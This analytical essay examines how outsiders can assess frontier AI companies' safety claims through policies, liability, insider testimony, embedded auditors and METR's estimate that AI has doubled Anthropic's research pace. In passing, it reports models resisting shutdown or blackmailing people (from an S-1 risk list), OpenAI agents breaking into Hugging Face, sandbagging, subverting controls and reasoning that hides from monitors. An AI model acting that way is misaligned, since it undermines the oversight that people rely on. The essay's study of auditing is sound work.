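Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's blog post, the only commitment in it that really bound the company was a pledge to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if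 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", which aims to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. Amodei argues that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. On this view, a company that pauses alone gives up its influence while its rivals carry on.

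The argument is coherent, but Anthropic could have made most of it in 2023, when it also had competitors. One clear change by 2026 was how much Anthropic stood to lose by pausing. Someone relying on the original pledge needed Anthropic to keep it in force until it mattered, recognise that its safeguards were inadequate, and then pause. If each step had an 80% chance, the pledge would have protected people only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

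Anthropic at least withdrew the pledge openly. Keeping it but always finding a reason not to apply it would have misled people for longer. Still, the episode is a good reason to give less weight to any promise a company can revise by itself, and to check which version is in force. By 8 July Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Anthropic's more recent commitments depend partly on other companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its share filing as a statement that it will host outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. This is easier to believe than the 2023 pledge because Anthropic would give up less by keeping it. It also offers less protection, since one large rival that refuses to slow down could release Anthropic from it.

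### What liability adds

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that firms can't get away with lying, and the law can make this assumption closer to true. California's SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

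Only the state's attorney general can sue under these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a false statement were worth $100 million to a company and the chance of a penalty were 10%, the expected fine for a single violation would be at most $100,000. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, but the company could be hurt far more if an investigation obtained internal documents or customers lost trust in it. No penalty under these rules appears to be public yet, so it isn't clear how strictly the attorney general will enforce them or what a court will consider reasonable.

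The exemption also leaves much room for opinion, so liability adds more credibility to specific facts than to general conclusions. An investigator can check a company's claim that it ran a test eight times by looking for the eight records. But to challenge a company's statement that it judges a risk to be low, the state would have to show that the judgement was unreasonable, and experts often disagree about that.

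Legal penalties can also lead companies to promise less, so readers may end up with fewer but more reliable promises. Under SB 53, the state could penalise a large developer for breaking any ambitious commitment in its framework. Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and says this framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defends this on grounds of flexibility as well.

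A company can lose much more under American securities law. Before selling shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if the statement contained a false material fact or left out one it needed. They generally don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports an expected valuation of more than $1 trillion. Compensation for even a small fall in the price of the shares sold could far exceed California's maximum fine.

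Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 filing to describe risks. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with the 38 pages of risks in the filing of SpaceX, a rival. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate properly.

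These warnings are less of an admission than they seem. A company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a risk that later happens, but it faces almost no penalty for listing one that doesn't. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A safe developer and an unsafe one would probably both warn that their models could cause a disaster, so the warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

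The more specific passages deserve more attention. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict. Anthropic also warned that it might discover some abilities only after deployment. Since Anthropic was unwilling to offer investors a guarantee, other readers shouldn't treat the judgements in its system cards as one, though these warnings don't show that any particular judgement is wrong.

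Securities law also protects only investors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. If a model harmed many people without affecting the share price, investors would have no losses to sue over, even if the filing had been misleading.

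### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees can sometimes contradict a company's official account, and companies have some power to stop them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by *Hindustan Times*, presents both sides of the dispute.

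The dispute followed a press report on 1 September that a new technique had made Astra more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

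OpenAI's research leaders said that the three safety researchers the company fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. They also said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, according to the statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

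The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

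Wang said the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. This fits poorly with the reason Wang says it gave her, although OpenAI may have objected to something else she did.

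Both sides' denials are weak evidence. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against critics would have a strong incentive to deny it, and so would employees who had leaked secrets. Better evidence would be the investigation's findings, the messages themselves, or a review by someone both sides trusted. Without these, an outsider can't determine why OpenAI dismissed the employees.

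The researchers' safety concern doesn't depend on the answer. They feared that new designs would let models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that people could then no longer monitor it. Understanding AI explains that Astra can pass information from later layers of its network back to earlier ones before it writes the next word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the resulting chain of computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But OpenAI had itself reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Its research leaders also agreed with the three that models will stay open to monitoring only if the whole industry commits to it.

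The dismissals may also affect what outsiders learn in future. In an open letter, the three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI not to use the case as a "pretext" to withdraw from work with outside auditors (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with such auditors.

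Employees' silence is weaker evidence of safety if they are afraid to report dangers. Suppose someone is 60% confident that a company's systems are safe, and that employees would report a serious danger 80% of the time but never raise a false alarm. Hearing nothing should raise that confidence to about 88%. If fear cuts the chance of a report to 20%, hearing nothing should raise that confidence from 60% to only about 65%.

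SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The list does not include outside research groups or journalists.

### What insiders know and which of them speak

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same period, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

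OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports that reply. But Robinson objected more broadly to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards, which he thinks makes periodic failures inevitable. A company can shelve one bad model and still work this way.

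Robinson was well placed to know how much time and care went into the safety reports. He had less basis for knowing whether OpenAI employed a former reactor engineer on a team he never dealt with, and he worded that claim cautiously. Colleagues who saw the same events could reasonably disagree with his judgement that the culture is broken. Insiders' testimony is most useful when it describes something they saw themselves and that other people can check.

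The employees who speak publicly are also not a random sample. In 2024 Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. Two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had reportedly been fired over alleged leaks, although Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it wasn't clear what information they were accused of leaking. People who leave unhappy have more reason to speak than people who stay, and some may want attention or a new job. Robinson acknowledged using a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone.

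Employees also have reasons not to criticize their company. Those who stay often hold shares that would lose value if the public thought the company was reckless, and critics risk their jobs and friendships. A handful of critics is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so even 1% of them would be 53 people who thought the company was reckless. Five resignations could come from a careful company with a few dissenters, or from a careless one where most people keep quiet.

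Insiders are more convincing when they give something up to speak or have no obvious reason to agree with a company's critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. Robinson is less worried about human extinction than many of the industry's critics, but he also concluded that OpenAI was not being careful enough. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called Robinson's core criticism, that AI companies have not adopted enough of the safety practices of other industries, "substantial and correct".

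## What outside auditors may see and publish

Company statements and the accounts of former employees would be easier to judge if someone outside the company could check them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises as embedded evaluators. How much readers can learn from these assessors depends on what each company shows them and lets them publish.

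### Four activities that people call audits

In 2026, the nonprofit METR did at least four kinds of work that people often call auditing, according to *Updates*, its list of publications.

The most familiar kind of outside audit is testing a model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams applied their own methods to early versions of GPT-5. The testers see the results themselves, so they have evidence that the company didn't supply. But the company still chooses which version they test and for how long.

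METR also reviews Anthropic's written arguments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that do AI research. Anthropic relied on its own test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and an internal survey, but its report only summarised the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A reviewer in this position can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but will usually miss a wrong number or a bad result that the company never mentioned.

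Auditors can also uncover new facts about a company's practices if they test its systems as well as read its rules. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which OpenAI gave one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. It reports that they found flaws and that OpenAI says it has fixed them, though the researchers have not verified the fixes.

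Investigators depend heavily on a company's own records of an event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the incident. OpenAI published its own account. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) explains that METR had not seen that account beforehand and that checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope. Readers therefore shouldn't take METR's report as confirmation of OpenAI's account.

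In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. METR did that work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and no one formally expected the results to affect a release.

### How access limits the conclusions

Most people can only send a model prompts and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need much more. An auditor limited to prompts must look for failures by trial and error, whereas one with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, or train the model a little further to see whether it reveals knowledge that prompts didn't bring out. Black-box access also makes it hard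 to tell which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights could run the model without the filter.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues also want auditors to see things outside the model, such as its training data, its documentation and the company's internal test results. These can show an auditor where to look. Each kind of access makes some conclusions possible and leaves others out of reach:

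| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Failures that the auditor manages to provoke | Rare failures, and whether the model or a filter prevented harm |
| Model internals | Behaviour that ordinary prompts don't bring out | How the model came to behave that way |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Whether the records are complete |
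| Staff interviews | What people do in practice, and what the auditor has overlooked | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to mention |
| Unreleased models | Risks from systems that only the company uses | Risks from any model the company doesn't show |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues' argument that auditors need more than the ability to prompt a model has held up fairly well. In Anthropic's blind exercise of 2025, only the team limited to prompts missed the planted flaw. But the tools for reading a model's internals are still unreliable, as AISI found when it tried to detect sandbagging, so an auditor with access to the weights can still miss a problem.

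Access to unreleased models matters because a developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Without access to internal models, METR could have assessed only the risks from released models.

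Auditors also need enough time to use their access. The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. More documents would not have helped them much without more people or more days.

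### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out some problems in the system they tested if the company described it accurately and left out nothing important. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.

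At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's claims. They also look at risks across the whole company, such as weak security or poor decision-making. An audit at this level could reveal that staff don't follow the published safety policy, which no test of the model would show. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A company that sets out to mislead its auditors could still succeed at this level.

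AAL-3 auditors would rely on still fewer assumptions when examining the company's systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to establish that the model it tested is the one the company runs, that nobody has deleted any logs, and that the company isn't running a more dangerous model on other computers. The company would have to let outsiders check its hardware and records thoroughly enough to show this, without exposing its secrets. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and early trials that would make such audits possible at a reasonable cost.

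An audit at any level can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to treat the finding as expired when those conditions change.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted its recommendations. That's a reason to examine them carefully, but the levels are useful even to someone who doesn't want more auditing.

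### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised that his company would do this, with "employee-like access". The two companies then signed quite different agreements.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on these risks.

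OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which specialises in how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

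Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the conditions the two groups accepted. The terms for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI are much vaguer, and the table marks them as unclear where public accounts don't specify them.

| Agreement | Scope | Duration | Right to publish | Company's right to redact | Right to reveal redactions |
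|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Unclear | Yes, without approval | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Yes, and METR may dispute them publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Four months | Two reports | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
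| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce may say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | The largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not final | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Unclear | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Unclear |

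METR's agreement with Anthropic is the closest to AAL-2 because it is the only one of the five that clearly covers a company's practices as well as its models and tests. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may partly check this in early 2027, since it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment that covers how test results affect release decisions.

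The OpenAI agreements also fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only to investigate questions it has agreed with OpenAI. It can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI must authorise them. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else at the company who approaches them. This rule may well discourage employees from raising safety concerns, particularly after OpenAI's recent dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

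OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has a point about standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that developers often differ in their approach. But Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier, also without a standard to follow.

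Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its evaluators, and METR is the only group in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. When "outside experts" have reviewed a risk report, it is therefore worth checking which tier they were in.

### What a reader misses when a company can redact

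If companies can block audit reports, the public sees only the reports that companies allow. Suppose auditors complete 100 audits and find a serious problem in 30 of them. If companies block 20 of those 30 reports, readers see 80 reports, of which 10 describe a serious problem, so the rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%.

Secret redactions do more harm to someone who reads a single report. Suppose the companies let all 100 reports be published but remove the serious finding from those 20 without leaving a trace. Ninety reports now look clean, but 20 of them (22%) conceal a serious problem, and the reader can't tell which ones.

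Letting auditors reveal that a company removed something helps readers only partly, because companies also remove harmless trade secrets. Suppose they remove trade secrets from half of the 70 reports that found no serious problem. Readers can then trust the 35 clean reports with no redactions. Another 55 reports look clean but have redactions, and 20 of those (36%) conceal a serious problem. Readers can distinguish those 20 from the other 35 only if the auditor may also say whether the missing material affected its conclusions.

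These invented figures show why the last column of the table matters. In their summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood did not have the right to reveal redactions independently. By contrast, METR's risk report on the four companies states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo, Transluce and METR (in its work at Anthropic) can now say something similar, which is an improvement.

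OpenAI still has other ways to limit what the public learns. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results for such models, even if it finds a serious problem. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but readers won't know whether OpenAI refused because the information was secret, wrong or embarrassing.

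A company can also influence a report without redacting anything. After OpenAI read a draft of the Hugging Face report, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Companies should have a chance to correct mistakes, and METR disclosed the edits, but a reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether the edits made the report more accurate or just gentler.

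### Protecting secrets without hiding risks

Companies have good reasons to want some control over what auditors see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that published findings would leak trade secrets, and companies also fear that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. A detailed report on a flaw could help attackers if it came out before the company had fixed it. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

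The hardest cases are those where a trade secret is also evidence about risk. For example, Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits to METR, but the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed feared that new architectures would make models harder to monitor. Without access to the architecture, METR might notice that a model had begun to write less of its reasoning, but would find it harder to work out why or to predict what the next design would do.

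Some of these worries have practical solutions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes controls that let its researchers see records only from models they have permission to study, and restrict most of its services to approved devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer, which is meant to keep auditors independent but could also ease the fear that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. The risk from unfixed flaws calls for delaying publication, which is much easier to justify than permanent redaction.

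Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive for the auditors to read. This might eventually work, but the Hugging Face investigators found their AI agents unreliable even when people could check the originals. An auditor who couldn't see the originals would have to trust the AI system and whoever set it up.

Auditors can also write two versions of a report, a redacted one for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Transluce will do part of this by giving its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can challenge OpenAI's managers if a redaction hides something serious, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. But the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.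 A regulator would be more independent, and developers already send officials their own safety reports, largely unredacted, under the EU's Code of Practice.

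## What independent reviews have found

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not doubled the pace of its AI research. METR was then examining the same question inside the company, using internal data, and in November it estimated that the pace had about doubled. This is one of the few safety-related claims that both a developer and an outside reviewer have examined in detail.

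### Anthropic's claim

If AI speeds up AI research, its risks may grow faster than people can prepare for them. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human involvement, though nobody claims this is happening yet.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic could reach the early-warning threshold in its safety framework. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic doesn't think its newest model is close to that. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate.

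In the second test, Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling due only to extra staff or computing power wouldn't count. The trend must also look likely to bring even faster progress.

In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its models had outgrown its best task-based tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded that its research speed had not yet doubled. Later that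 month, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the August report, which METR could read. Its central estimate of the overall speed-up was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate because this is less than 2, but someone who read only that wording could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. Brinsa notes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more.

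### What METR examined

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts reprinted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of merged code, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information for the same reason.

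METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

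The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other analytical choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

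METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a number METR considers very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and does little important research by itself, although they saw signs that this could soon change.

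The staff's estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, people who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

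METR also describes ways its estimate could be wrong. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

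### Whether the two estimates conflict

"Not doubled" and "about twice as fast" look like opposite answers, but Anthropic and METR weren't answering quite the same question.

One difference is that METR's figure of 1.9 covers progress from every source, while Anthropic's threshold is for acceleration that comes in substantial part from AI. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR's headline figure therefore doesn't measure what AI contributed. That lower figure wouldn't by itself put Anthropic below its threshold, since AI has to account for only a substantial part of the doubling.

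The baselines also differ. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic has to compare it with, among other things, its fastest sustained rate of progress without much help from AI. If that rate was faster than the average over METR's period, the same recent progress would be a smaller multiple of it.

METR also had newer data than Anthropic used in its public documents. Its analysis included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. Some of the gap between the September statement and the November estimate may therefore be real acceleration visible only in the newer models' scores.

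| Estimate | What it covers | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | One leading indicator | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | Acceleration, as Mowshowitz reports it | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Acceleration without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR, main measurement | Anthropic's benchmark index, including those models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
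| METR, with all developers' models | Benchmark scores across the industry | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | Capabilities on well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The evidence is also too imprecise to settle whether the pace had doubled. Treating METR's interval for the index as a rough probability distribution puts about 40% of the probability above 2. It would be reasonable to conclude from the same data either that the pace had probably not doubled or that it was about twice as fast.

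METR criticized the emphasis of the August report's public version but didn't refute Anthropic's statement. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An outsider with only that version could not have discovered the understatement.

People often confuse the pace of progress with the output of individual researchers. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the gain in researchers' output, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every economic model he tried gave more than a twofold gain from coding agents alone. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. Even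 if he is right, models were not necessarily improving twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and experiments. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its policy.

### Low risk, but perhaps past the threshold

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the matching section of the August report. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

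Both judgements can be right because the threshold measures speed and is meant to prompt precautions before the models themselves become dangerous. "Plausible" is also weaker than it may sound. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works for METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, so she relied on public evidence. More access narrowed the range of reasonable answers, but METR's project team still disagreed about how to interpret the data.

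### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

The redactions matter most for METR's conclusions about future progress. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. It changed its mind several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. A second opinion would be especially useful here, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible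 interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

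If a particular research method has made Anthropic much faster, publishing it could speed up every competitor, which is a better argument for secrecy than commercial interest alone. But this only justifies keeping the details from rivals. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let officials examine the evidence without giving it to other companies. METR may also be able to publish more in future, because its October agreement with Anthropic limits redactions to narrower categories.

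McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how the company measured up to its safety framework. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again said it planned to publish more soon. No such report appears to be public yet.

### Anthropic's change of position

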